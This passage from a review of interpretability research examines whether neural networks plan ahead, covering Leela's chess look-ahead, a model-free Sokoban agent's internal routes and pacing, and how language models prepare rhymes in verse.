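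The discarded solutions also give a rough idea of how often Leela depends on the route that Jenner and colleagues found. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still led at the second-last layer. When they cut the route in layer 12, the right move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar route in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other paths, but Leela may still have been able to find the move without looking ahead in many of the puzzles.

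Puzzles also do not represent chess as a whole. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a newer Leela network further on puzzles alone. It became better at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play without search. Mechanisms that help with sacrifices and forced mates may therefore contribute less to ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they point out that people also judge many positions without calculating.

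### Could tactical heuristics produce the same pattern?

Cruz admits that he cannot tell whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Suppose the network had learned a rule for puzzles like the one with the knight: sacrifice the knight near the king if a pawn has to take it and a rook can then give mate. To apply this rule, the network would have to check whether a rook can reach h4 and what it would attack from there, and then send the result to g6. Patching h4, cutting the route to g6, or blocking the rook heads would each spoil the result. A probe could also find h4. The rule would thus produce all the main findings without the network ever representing the whole board as it will stand after Black's capture.

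Even so, a network with this rule uses information about the third move to choose the first, which is enough to count as look-ahead. The experiments are strong evidence against a shallower heuristic that scores the sacrifice without considering the move that follows it. They do not settle whether Leela looks ahead with a general model of chess or with a collection of tactical rules.

Some of the features Lin and colleagues found show how such rules can concern the future without simulating it. One is active on squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. This definition correctly described 98 per cent of the activations they sampled. Although the check is only a possibility, a network can compute the feature from the current position.

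The newer network also misjudged a position in which White could give mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. It gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and a different capture 36 per cent. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 92 per cent. A program that worked out the position after the queen's move would find that it was mate with or without the g2 pawn. The network appears to have been weighing signs of danger and opportunity instead, although it may have detected the mate and still favoured a safer move, as Leela did in the discarded solutions.

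Processing a move in deeper layers is not a reliable sign of look-ahead either. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that, as the skill level of an adjustable eight-layer network rose, the heads with the most influence on knight forks tended to lie in deeper layers. A network can recognise a fork from the geometry of a single move, so stronger play may use deeper layers even when there is no long line to follow.

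The opponent's moves provide some of the best evidence against a move-by-move simulation. Such a simulation would need Black's reply to reach the position where the rook gives mate, but Jenner and colleagues and Cruz both found that patching the reply's target square had little effect when that square differed from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's moves, but they read the fourth move less accurately than the fifth, even though a simulation would have to produce the fourth first. The network may still store replies in a form that these methods miss.

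A collection of unrelated rules does not fit all the evidence either. The piece-movement heads serve many different puzzles, and the head in layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of squares at different points in a line. Leela seems to have reusable parts that find what a piece could do from a square it has not reached and pass that information to the earlier move that makes it possible. These parts perform some of the functions of an internal model. A full model would also let Leela update the whole board after a hypothetical move and continue from the new position, but none of the studies shows it doing this.

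An intervention on the opponent's reply could help decide between the two accounts. Researchers could give Leela the pattern for an unusual reply to the knight's move, much as Beckmann and colleagues gave the taxi network a false position, then use a probe to see which third move it prepares. If Leela uses a general model, the third move should change to the best answer to that reply. If it uses a rule about knight sacrifices and rook mates, the move would probably remain h4. But researchers would first have to find where Leela stores the opponent's replies in a form that it uses.

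## Planning in agents trained without a built-in model

Leela learned from the results of searches, so any look-ahead inside it could be a compressed form of those searches. An agent that learns only from rewards has no search to copy, so if it plans, it must have learned to plan during training. The best-studied agent of this kind plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Why greedy play fails in Sokoban

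In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so some pushes are irreversible. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there. The levels in these studies have a playing area of 8 × 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small fraction of a point for each step.

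Suppose a level has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the passage turns a corner just beyond it. The agent starts in the first room with one box, and the nearest target is in the doorway. The other box and its target are in the second room. A greedy agent pushes the first box into the doorway and collects a point, but now it can't reach the second room, and pushing the box further would wedge it in the corner. The agent should have walked through the doorway first, pushed the second box onto its target and then come back for the first. Pushing the first box into the doorway looks like a good move unless the agent considers that it still has to reach the second room.

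Sokoban is unlikely to have a general shortcut because it is PSPACE-complete, meaning roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

### An agent with no model and no search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network they called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It keeps a separate list of activations for every square of the board. Its best version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move; each run is called a tick. The activations carry over from one move to the next, so the network could store a plan in them.

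The agent had no built-in model of the game and no built-in search procedure. It learned by trial and error, using a standard method that makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than expected.

The researchers judged planning by behaviour. They thought a planner should cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from fairly little data and play better when given more time. After a billion steps of training, the agent, DRC, solved 99 per cent of new levels in the easiest set. Two rival networks had parts designed for planning. One, which predicts possible futures with a learned model, solved 84 per cent, and the other, which has a standard planning calculation built in, solved 56 per cent. DRC also coped with seven boxes after training on four, and its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

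Guez and colleagues tested whether extra time helped the agent by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, so that the network ran repeatedly on the same picture. Its success rate rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network, which did not keep its activations arranged by square, showed no such gain. A delay would not help an agent that looks up a stored response, so DRC was probably using the extra steps to compute what to do. Its behaviour does not show whether it was comparing possible futures or refining a rough guess.

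### Reading the agent's route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replicated the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their 1.29-million-parameter version solved 99.3 per cent of the easiest test levels and 76.6 per cent of a harder set. Six extra steps of thinking time raised its success rate on the harder set by 4.7 per cent. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained another copy in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

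Both teams used probes to look for a route. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own path. On most squares nothing will happen, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". The teams therefore used the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and R is the share of the real cases that it finds. On difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues obtained 86.4 per cent for the boxes and 72.3 per cent for the agent. Their box probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

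Bush and colleagues found that a probe needed only the activations at the square in question, and that similar probes applied directly to the board did far worse. The board probes are a weak baseline, because one square of the board, or even a patch of nine, contains little information about a distant target. Still, the result shows that the network brings information about the rest of the level to each square.

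The probe also showed how the routes developed. In one level, the route first ran down a corridor to a nearby target. This short route would have left the box blocking the corridor, cutting the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced it. In other levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met.

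This resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of positions examined. If each position has b continuations and the solution is d moves long, a search from one end may examine about bᵈ positions, while searches from both ends may examine about 2bᵈᐟ². With b = 3 and d = 10, that is 59,049 positions compared with 486.

When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, its routes improved over those ticks, as measured by the probes' F1 scores. They also tested copies of the agent saved after every million steps of early training, and copies with more readable routes gained more from extra time. Route readability and the benefit from extra time might both simply increase with training, so this correlation is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

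Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels the agent solved when given six thinking steps but failed without them. Without the extra time to think, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, the kind of greedy mistake that blocks a doorway.

### Sending the agent another way

Both teams altered these routes to find out whether the agent uses them. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole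 level by the long route.

| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Box goes the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random patterns of similar size succeeded in about 28 to 34 per cent of trials for the agent's path and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's.

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that these were toy levels, most of which require no long-term planning. They tested 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels instead. They also criticised the practice of adding a fixed pattern, which may push the activations too far or not far enough. Their method makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α,

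h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the list of activations and p is the probe's list of weights. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They say that they needed this method to get an effect on difficult levels.

Altering the box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. Many failures came from pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it later had to leave. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when a trial counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Altering the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases on average, or 20.7 per cent by the looser measure.

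This result and Bush and colleagues' 98.8 per cent come from experiments that measured different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Bush and colleagues altered several squares and kept blocking the short route at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the current square and checked the next action. The agent's planned path also seems to matter mainly when the agent is walking freely, as it was in the levels with two ways to reach the boxes. While it is pushing a box, the box's route takes priority. The difficult levels give better evidence about ordinary play, while the handmade levels give better evidence about whether an altered route can guide a whole episode. The two studies are not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both and the 2024 paper adapted some of its probes from Bush and colleagues' work.

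When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing the agent along a poor route, it usually found and followed a better one. So the agent keeps revising its route to suit the current board, rather than just carrying out a stored sequence of moves.

### Pacing to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a small loop at the start of a level and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though this loses points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They concluded that the agent had learned to pace because pacing gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

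The evidence is fairly strong. At the start of a cycle on difficult levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51.1 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of idle steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then spent 30 steps or more following the path it would have taken after pacing.

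They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still instead of pacing, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. There would be little reason to expect this substitution if the pacing were mere clumsiness.

The agent could pace without judging that it needs more time. A probe for whether it was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering "yes", and Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the network probably doesn't represent being in a cycle. It may have learned a simpler response, such as moving about harmlessly while no route is strong enough to determine a push.

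Facchin's bartender and the pacing agent both use action to make a mental task easier. The bartender lines up glasses in the order of the drinks, which leaves less to remember. The agent's loop leaves the board unchanged and gives the agent no new information about where the boxes should go, and standing still works about as well. Pacing only gives the agent more time, and the improvement happens in activations that last from one step to the next.

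A network that carries no activations from one step to the next should gain nothing from waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a ResNet, a deep network that here processed the board afresh at every step. A probe could read future box moves from its activations with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent, but its routes did not improve with further steps. The ResNet computed the routes across its layers in a single forward pass.

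### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the probes had been combining signals that a researcher can read directly. They examined the network's 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one activation per square, and found 59 "path channels" that hold parts of the planned route. For example, high activity at a square in a box-right channel means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right.

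The route depends on stored activity as well as the current picture. When the researchers erased the earlier contents of the path channels and let the network recompute them from the board, the number of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. The number fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The board contains everything needed to work out a route, but the agent usually can't do so quickly enough to start again at every step.

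Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two squares right across an open floor. Going down first is as good as going right first, and the network chooses between the two roughly as follows.

1. It detects the box and the target, and activates the down and right channels on a few squares near each.
2. Sets of weights called plan extension kernels copy this activity to neighbouring squares. In the right channel, a route from the box spreads to the right, while a route traced back from the target spreads to the left.
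3. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.
4. Walls and the target contribute negative activity, which keeps the route from running into a wall or past the target.
5. Meanwhile, the down and right channels suppress each other on the box's square. The down channel's weights are slightly stronger, so it wins the tie, and the kernels spread the result along the route.
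6. Channels for the agent's movement copy the box's route, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push. Further channels extract the next move.
7. After the push, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the route that the agent has completed.

When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

The kernels also let the network back out of a dead end. In a larger level, a route growing back from the target went up a passage, turned and met a wall. Negative activity from the wall spread back along the route and weakened it, so that another route could develop from an earlier junction. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network no longer backed out, and its planned route went straight through the wall.

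This account also explains an earlier failure on larger boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the agent to these boards by replacing its final stage, which works only on boards of the original size, with probes for the next action. The altered agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than its training levels in both dimensions. But on a simple zig-zag course it failed beyond 15 × 15 squares, no matter how long it waited.

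The network fails on long routes because its stored activity fades as a route gets longer. If each extension kept 90 per cent of the activity, for example, only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) would remain after 20 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the stored activity by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the network unstable, with routes stuck in loops and activity elsewhere changing at random. Repairing a predictable failure by correcting the weights is good evidence for this account.

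Four more networks trained from different starting points had similar channels and kernels, so the result is probably not an accident of one training run. But all five networks had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRCs of other sizes, in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. They leave open whether agents of any general design would learn to plan in any environment.

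### Consequences or only a route?

An agent that calculates a list of moves afresh has an internal model only if it also has something that gives the result of a move. The plan extension kernels do part of this. Pushing a box right changes its position from (x, y) to (x + 1, y), and the kernel for that direction moves activity by the same amount. It applies the same weights at every square, so the network doesn't have to store a separate answer for each position. The negative activity at walls marks some moves as impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, which is the simplest kind of internal model.

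The network can thus work out where a push would take a box, but nobody has shown it producing the whole board after the push. In one level, the 2024 agent kept trying to put two boxes onto the same target. It could find a possible route for each box without properly accounting for how one box's arrival would affect the other. The blocked-corridor example suggests that the agent sometimes does account for such effects. The 2025 study does not explain how the agent does this, how it switches between boxes, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level can alter its choice of route.

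The network's method of comparing routes is limited too. Bush and colleagues count the replacement of a bad route as evaluation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that there was no explicit search, because they could find no separate value for each plan. The suppression between channels, which they discovered later, does select among competing routes, but not by adding up the length of each. Shorter routes normally win because the network completes them sooner. In a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, Taufeeque's team started the network with all but two squares of each route already drawn in, and it chose the longer one because that route reached its destination with stronger activity. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won.

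Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The term fits if selecting and revising routes towards targets counts as pursuing a goal this way, but it would be misleading if readers took it to mean that the agent calculates the reward of each possible future and picks the highest.

The agent responds to changed conditions better than the taxi network does. Bush and colleagues added or removed walls partway through a level and show examples in which the agent formed a suitable new route. But the agent, like the chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates, receives the board and not the rules, so it could not respond in the same way to a new rule that allowed pulling.

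The network's planning is only partly decoupled from the board. Its planned route can include pushes that may be 50 steps ahead, and the route can grow while the board stays the same. But the picture of the board remains available throughout, and no experiment has shown that the network continues to plan once it is removed. The network's errors give some support to the idea that it has a model. When researchers change its internal representation so that a wall registers as passable, it plans a route that the real wall would block. The two sides can disagree about whether that plan is mistaken, as they can about the taxi network's errors.

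The kernels also bear on Facchin's claim that a network's connections are not representations. The weights that extend a route to the right correspond to something specific, since they move activity across the grid as a push moves a box across the floor. They therefore look like a structural analogue of the push, but this likeness alone does not show that the weights can represent anything accurately or inaccurately. Facchin's point that fixed connections do not track the input still holds, since only the activations follow the particular box.

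## Planning for later words in language models

The Sokoban agent keeps its route on a grid that matches the board, so researchers knew roughly where to look for a plan. A language model has no such grid. It writes one token at a time, yet it can produce a line of verse that makes sense and ends in a rhyme. When the model starts the line, the rhyming word is an absent target, because it is not yet in the text and the line could still end differently.

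### Two ways to reach a rhyme

Suppose a model has to write a line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways it could do this. It could plan, by choosing a word such as "rabbit" in advance and then picking the other words to lead up to it. Or it could improvise, by writing a sensible line about hunger and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

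A language model can improvise a rhyme fairly easily because the first line stays in its input. It can refer back to "grab it" when it needs a rhyme, much as Facchin's traveller can look at a sign when she reaches the station. A good rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning. Better evidence would be an internal state that corresponds to the later word, exists before the model begins the line, and affects the words in between.

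Early studies looked only for signs of later words in a model's activations. Nainani and colleagues recount that in 2023 Koyena Pal and colleagues trained a probe that could predict a model's output four tokens ahead, though only from some layers. In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine asked whether models prepare information for later tokens or merely leave traces that happen to be useful. They found little sign of later tokens in small models and modest signs in larger ones.

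Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why such results can't establish that a model is planning. If a model is writing the series 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict the number several places ahead, but the model needs only the previous number to write each one.

### The "rabbit" plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provided the first detailed causal evidence of planning for later words. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

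Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore approximated the model with simpler features, as Lin and colleagues later did with a chess network. Between its attention steps, a transformer has blocks of units that work on one token position at a time. A transcoder is an extra network that learns to imitate such a block. In its basic form,

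z = f(W₁h + b₁), h̃ = W₂z + b₂,

where h is the block's input, z is a long list of features, h̃ is the estimate of the block's output, f is a simple function, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers learned in training. Because few features are active at a time, a researcher can label each one by reading the texts that activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues used a version that works across layers and has 30 million features. They traced an output as follows.

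1. They ran the model on a prompt and recorded the active features. They added a correction wherever the features failed to reproduce the original activations, and kept the original attention weights.
2. They worked backwards from the output word, calculating how much each feature contributed to later features and to the word itself.
3. They removed the weak links and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. This gave them a diagram of how the model might have produced the word.
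4. They tested the diagram by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the approximation, which may work differently from the model. The method also can't explain why an attention head attends to some tokens and not others. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are ones where it worked.

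Haiku followed the line about the carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the last word back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end. The researchers had expected to find improvisation.

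The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This change in the middle of the line is the best evidence against improvisation, because suppressing the "rabbit" features should not have removed the comparison if the model chose its rhyme only at the end.

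In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from a different poem. They did this at one token at a time, and it affected the last word only at the line break. Because they altered features for particular words, the result does not show that the model stops using the sound of "grab it" later in the line.

They also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line that ended in "light", for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", but the mention of a meadow earlier in the line makes it fit. One of the lines they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents something about the animal as well as the word.

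Suppressing a feature that was already active is better evidence that the model had a plan of its own than adding a feature, which shows what the model does with a plan the experimenters supplied. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their transcoder lacked the right features for the other half, or the model does not always plan. Researchers elsewhere cannot repeat the experiment because Haiku's weights are not public.

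In the carrot couplet, at least, Haiku represents a goal beforehand and chooses earlier words because of it, so it meets the definition of planning. This does not show that it has an internal model. It may have learned that comparisons often end with animal names, in which case it could write "like" without working out the rest of the line.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the findings of the Haiku study, which Ameisen also worked on, into two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation of a word or concept that causes the model to write it at least two tokens later. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that suits the word.

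Their example of the difference between forward and backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But the model could write "is" without knowing which city comes next, so it would probably not be planning backward.

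They looked for both kinds in five open-weight Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model gave "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

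At the word "is", the successful model had active features for accountants and accounting, which activated other features that promote the right article. When Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the noun features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help. Zeroing or multiplying the noun features had little effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

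The noun features might push the output towards "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied these features while holding all others fixed, so that only a direct push could have an effect. The intervention now hurt as often as it helped, which suggests that the intermediate features for articles are important.

Another possibility is that the models treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" before it writes "1" and is less likely to have stored "is 1" as a unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often calculate the answer but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", because they had difficulty using the answer to choose the verb.

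These experiments are good evidence of both kinds of planning, but the planned word is only one word after the one being written. The medium-sized models seem to have a weaker form of the same mechanism. They had far fewer active noun features when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded.

### Couplets without much preparation

A couplet requires the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each Qwen-3 model write a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. The figure rises to about 80 per cent when it includes pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

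The larger models seemed to find their rhymes late. One of them followed a line ending in "stayed" with a line ending in "shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy features for the sound "-ayed" into the second, where the sound features promoted "laid".

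Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, or up to 60 per cent counting shared vowels. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but only backward planning would distinguish a planning model from an improvising one here. An improvising model could also switch rhymes, because the features represent the sound of a word already in the input, and any model that uses this sound to find a rhyme will change its rhyme when the sound changes.

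To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took second lines that the models had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and had the models complete it, this time always steering towards the new rhyme. If the models had planned backward, the lines first written with steering should have made the new rhyme easier to reach. The steering had changed words in the middle of those lines, but the changes did not have this effect.

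This test may miss some preparation, because the steering was still pushing the model towards the new rhyme and could have hidden a small advantage of the better line. When Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly all the original lines but only about 60 per cent of the altered ones. They note that the first figure is inflated because they had selected couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

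They also found a few features that prepare for a word a short distance ahead, such as one that promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to a model continuing a children's story, it sometimes wrote a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Qwen-3 can apparently prepare the last few words of a line, while Haiku sometimes prepares the whole line.

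### Where models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether other models also use the line break to store the coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at a single token. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, a probe at the line break did much better. It also did better than probes at the first few words of the second line, and this advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the advantage over a probe at the first word rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clear only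 in the largest models.

Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", which have similar meanings and differ mainly in sound. They patched activations from the "fear" line into a run on the "fright" line, one token at a time, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

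In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78), with the peak at layer 33. In earlier layers, replacing those at the rhyme word had a larger effect, but this effect fell sharply around layer 30 as the effect at the line break rose. No other model showed this shift. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at all layers at once.

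| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but the models seem to rely mainly on going back to the rhyme word later. Patching that word remained effective even in late layers, by which point the line break should already have held a copy of the old rhyme. This copy resembles the count that Huang and Chang could read from the late shape tokens but that the counting network did not use.

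The figures for Gemma-3-27B come from five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, so the 63 per cent is a rough estimate. But the difference from the other models is large, and Ma and Rui found the same pattern with far more lines when they steered the models with average differences between rhymes.

They also traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. At the line break, they replaced the outputs of just five attention heads with outputs carrying information about the new rhyme word. This redirected 57 per cent of completions, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything. Replacing the outputs of the blocks between attention steps had no effect. This looks more like copying a sound from one token to another than choosing a word.

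The experiment does not show whether the copied sound shapes the rest of the line. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme. The model reads the rhyme from their "planning site", but it could do so and still improvise the words leading up to the rhyme.

### Does every model plan?

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, based on tests of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

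For each of ten rhyme sounds, the researchers averaged each model's activations over 85 first lines. They then steered the model from one sound to another by adding 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to its activations at a single token of a new first line. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all the models, and in most it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

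The second finding agrees with Ma and Rui's result for Gemma-3-27B. It also suggests that size alone does not explain the handover, since Gemma2 9B shows it and is much smaller than the Qwen and Llama models that lack it. The first finding is weaker evidence of planning than Maar and colleagues suggest, because changing the sound stored at "brick" to that of "pain" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and a model that improvises would respond to either change.

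Their more important evidence comes from a test they call regeneration. Suppose a model has followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers remove the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to finish the second line. If it still chooses a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the remaining words must favour that rhyme. All the models passed. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

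This test can detect preparation, which the test of whether the model rhymes at all cannot. But it removes only the last word, so it also counts preparation that began just before the end. A line that reaches "in the" already makes "night" more likely, even if the model wrote the earlier words without preparing for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues report that, in Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme usually affect the output only towards the end of the line. Removing the last three or four words instead of one would show how much further back the preparation goes.

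The subject of the poem may also favour a rhyme. "Night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning, so if the first line ends in one of them, a second line on the same subject may end in another. The steering may also carry over some of this meaning, because it uses averages of activations from lines that end in these words. This could raise the scores for some sounds, but it would not explain the results for all of them.

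These differences explain much of the conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's results. Maar and colleagues test whether a line favours its rhyme more than chance would predict, and a model can pass by preparing a little near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen test whether, when steering is already pushing the model towards a new rhyme, a line written for that rhyme makes it easier to reach than the old line does. A model that prepares only its last phrase could pass the first test and fail the second.

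The two papers conflict less over "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues asked questions such as which large mammal is endangered, and steered the models between answers such as "elephant" and "whale". In all 23 models, the choice of article shifted to match the new noun. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the models chose the right article without help, which small models often failed to do. A weak mechanism in the small models would produce both results, and Hanna and Ameisen found traces of one. The prompts also differed, because Maar and colleagues first showed the models two answers that began with an article.

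A small test with Gemma3 27B supports the view that the later word can influence the earlier one. The model had to give the number of keys left after someone lost 4 out of 7. Steering it towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93 per cent of completions and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed something about the answer as well as the verb. But the effect varied a great deal between prompts, and this was one of the largest effects.

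### A sound or a word

The studies also differ in what they count as the goal. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, such as "rabbit". Most of the steering in the open models targets a sound that many words share. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a model end its line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed the probability by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

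A stored sound is also much closer to the input than a chosen word. The sound "-ayed" is already in "stayed", whereas "rabbit" appears nowhere in the first line about the carrot, and the model has to select it from several words that would fit. Even Gemma3 27B doesn't need its copy of the sound at the line break to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to either the line break or the rhyme word, the model still rhymed well, and it failed only when they blocked both.

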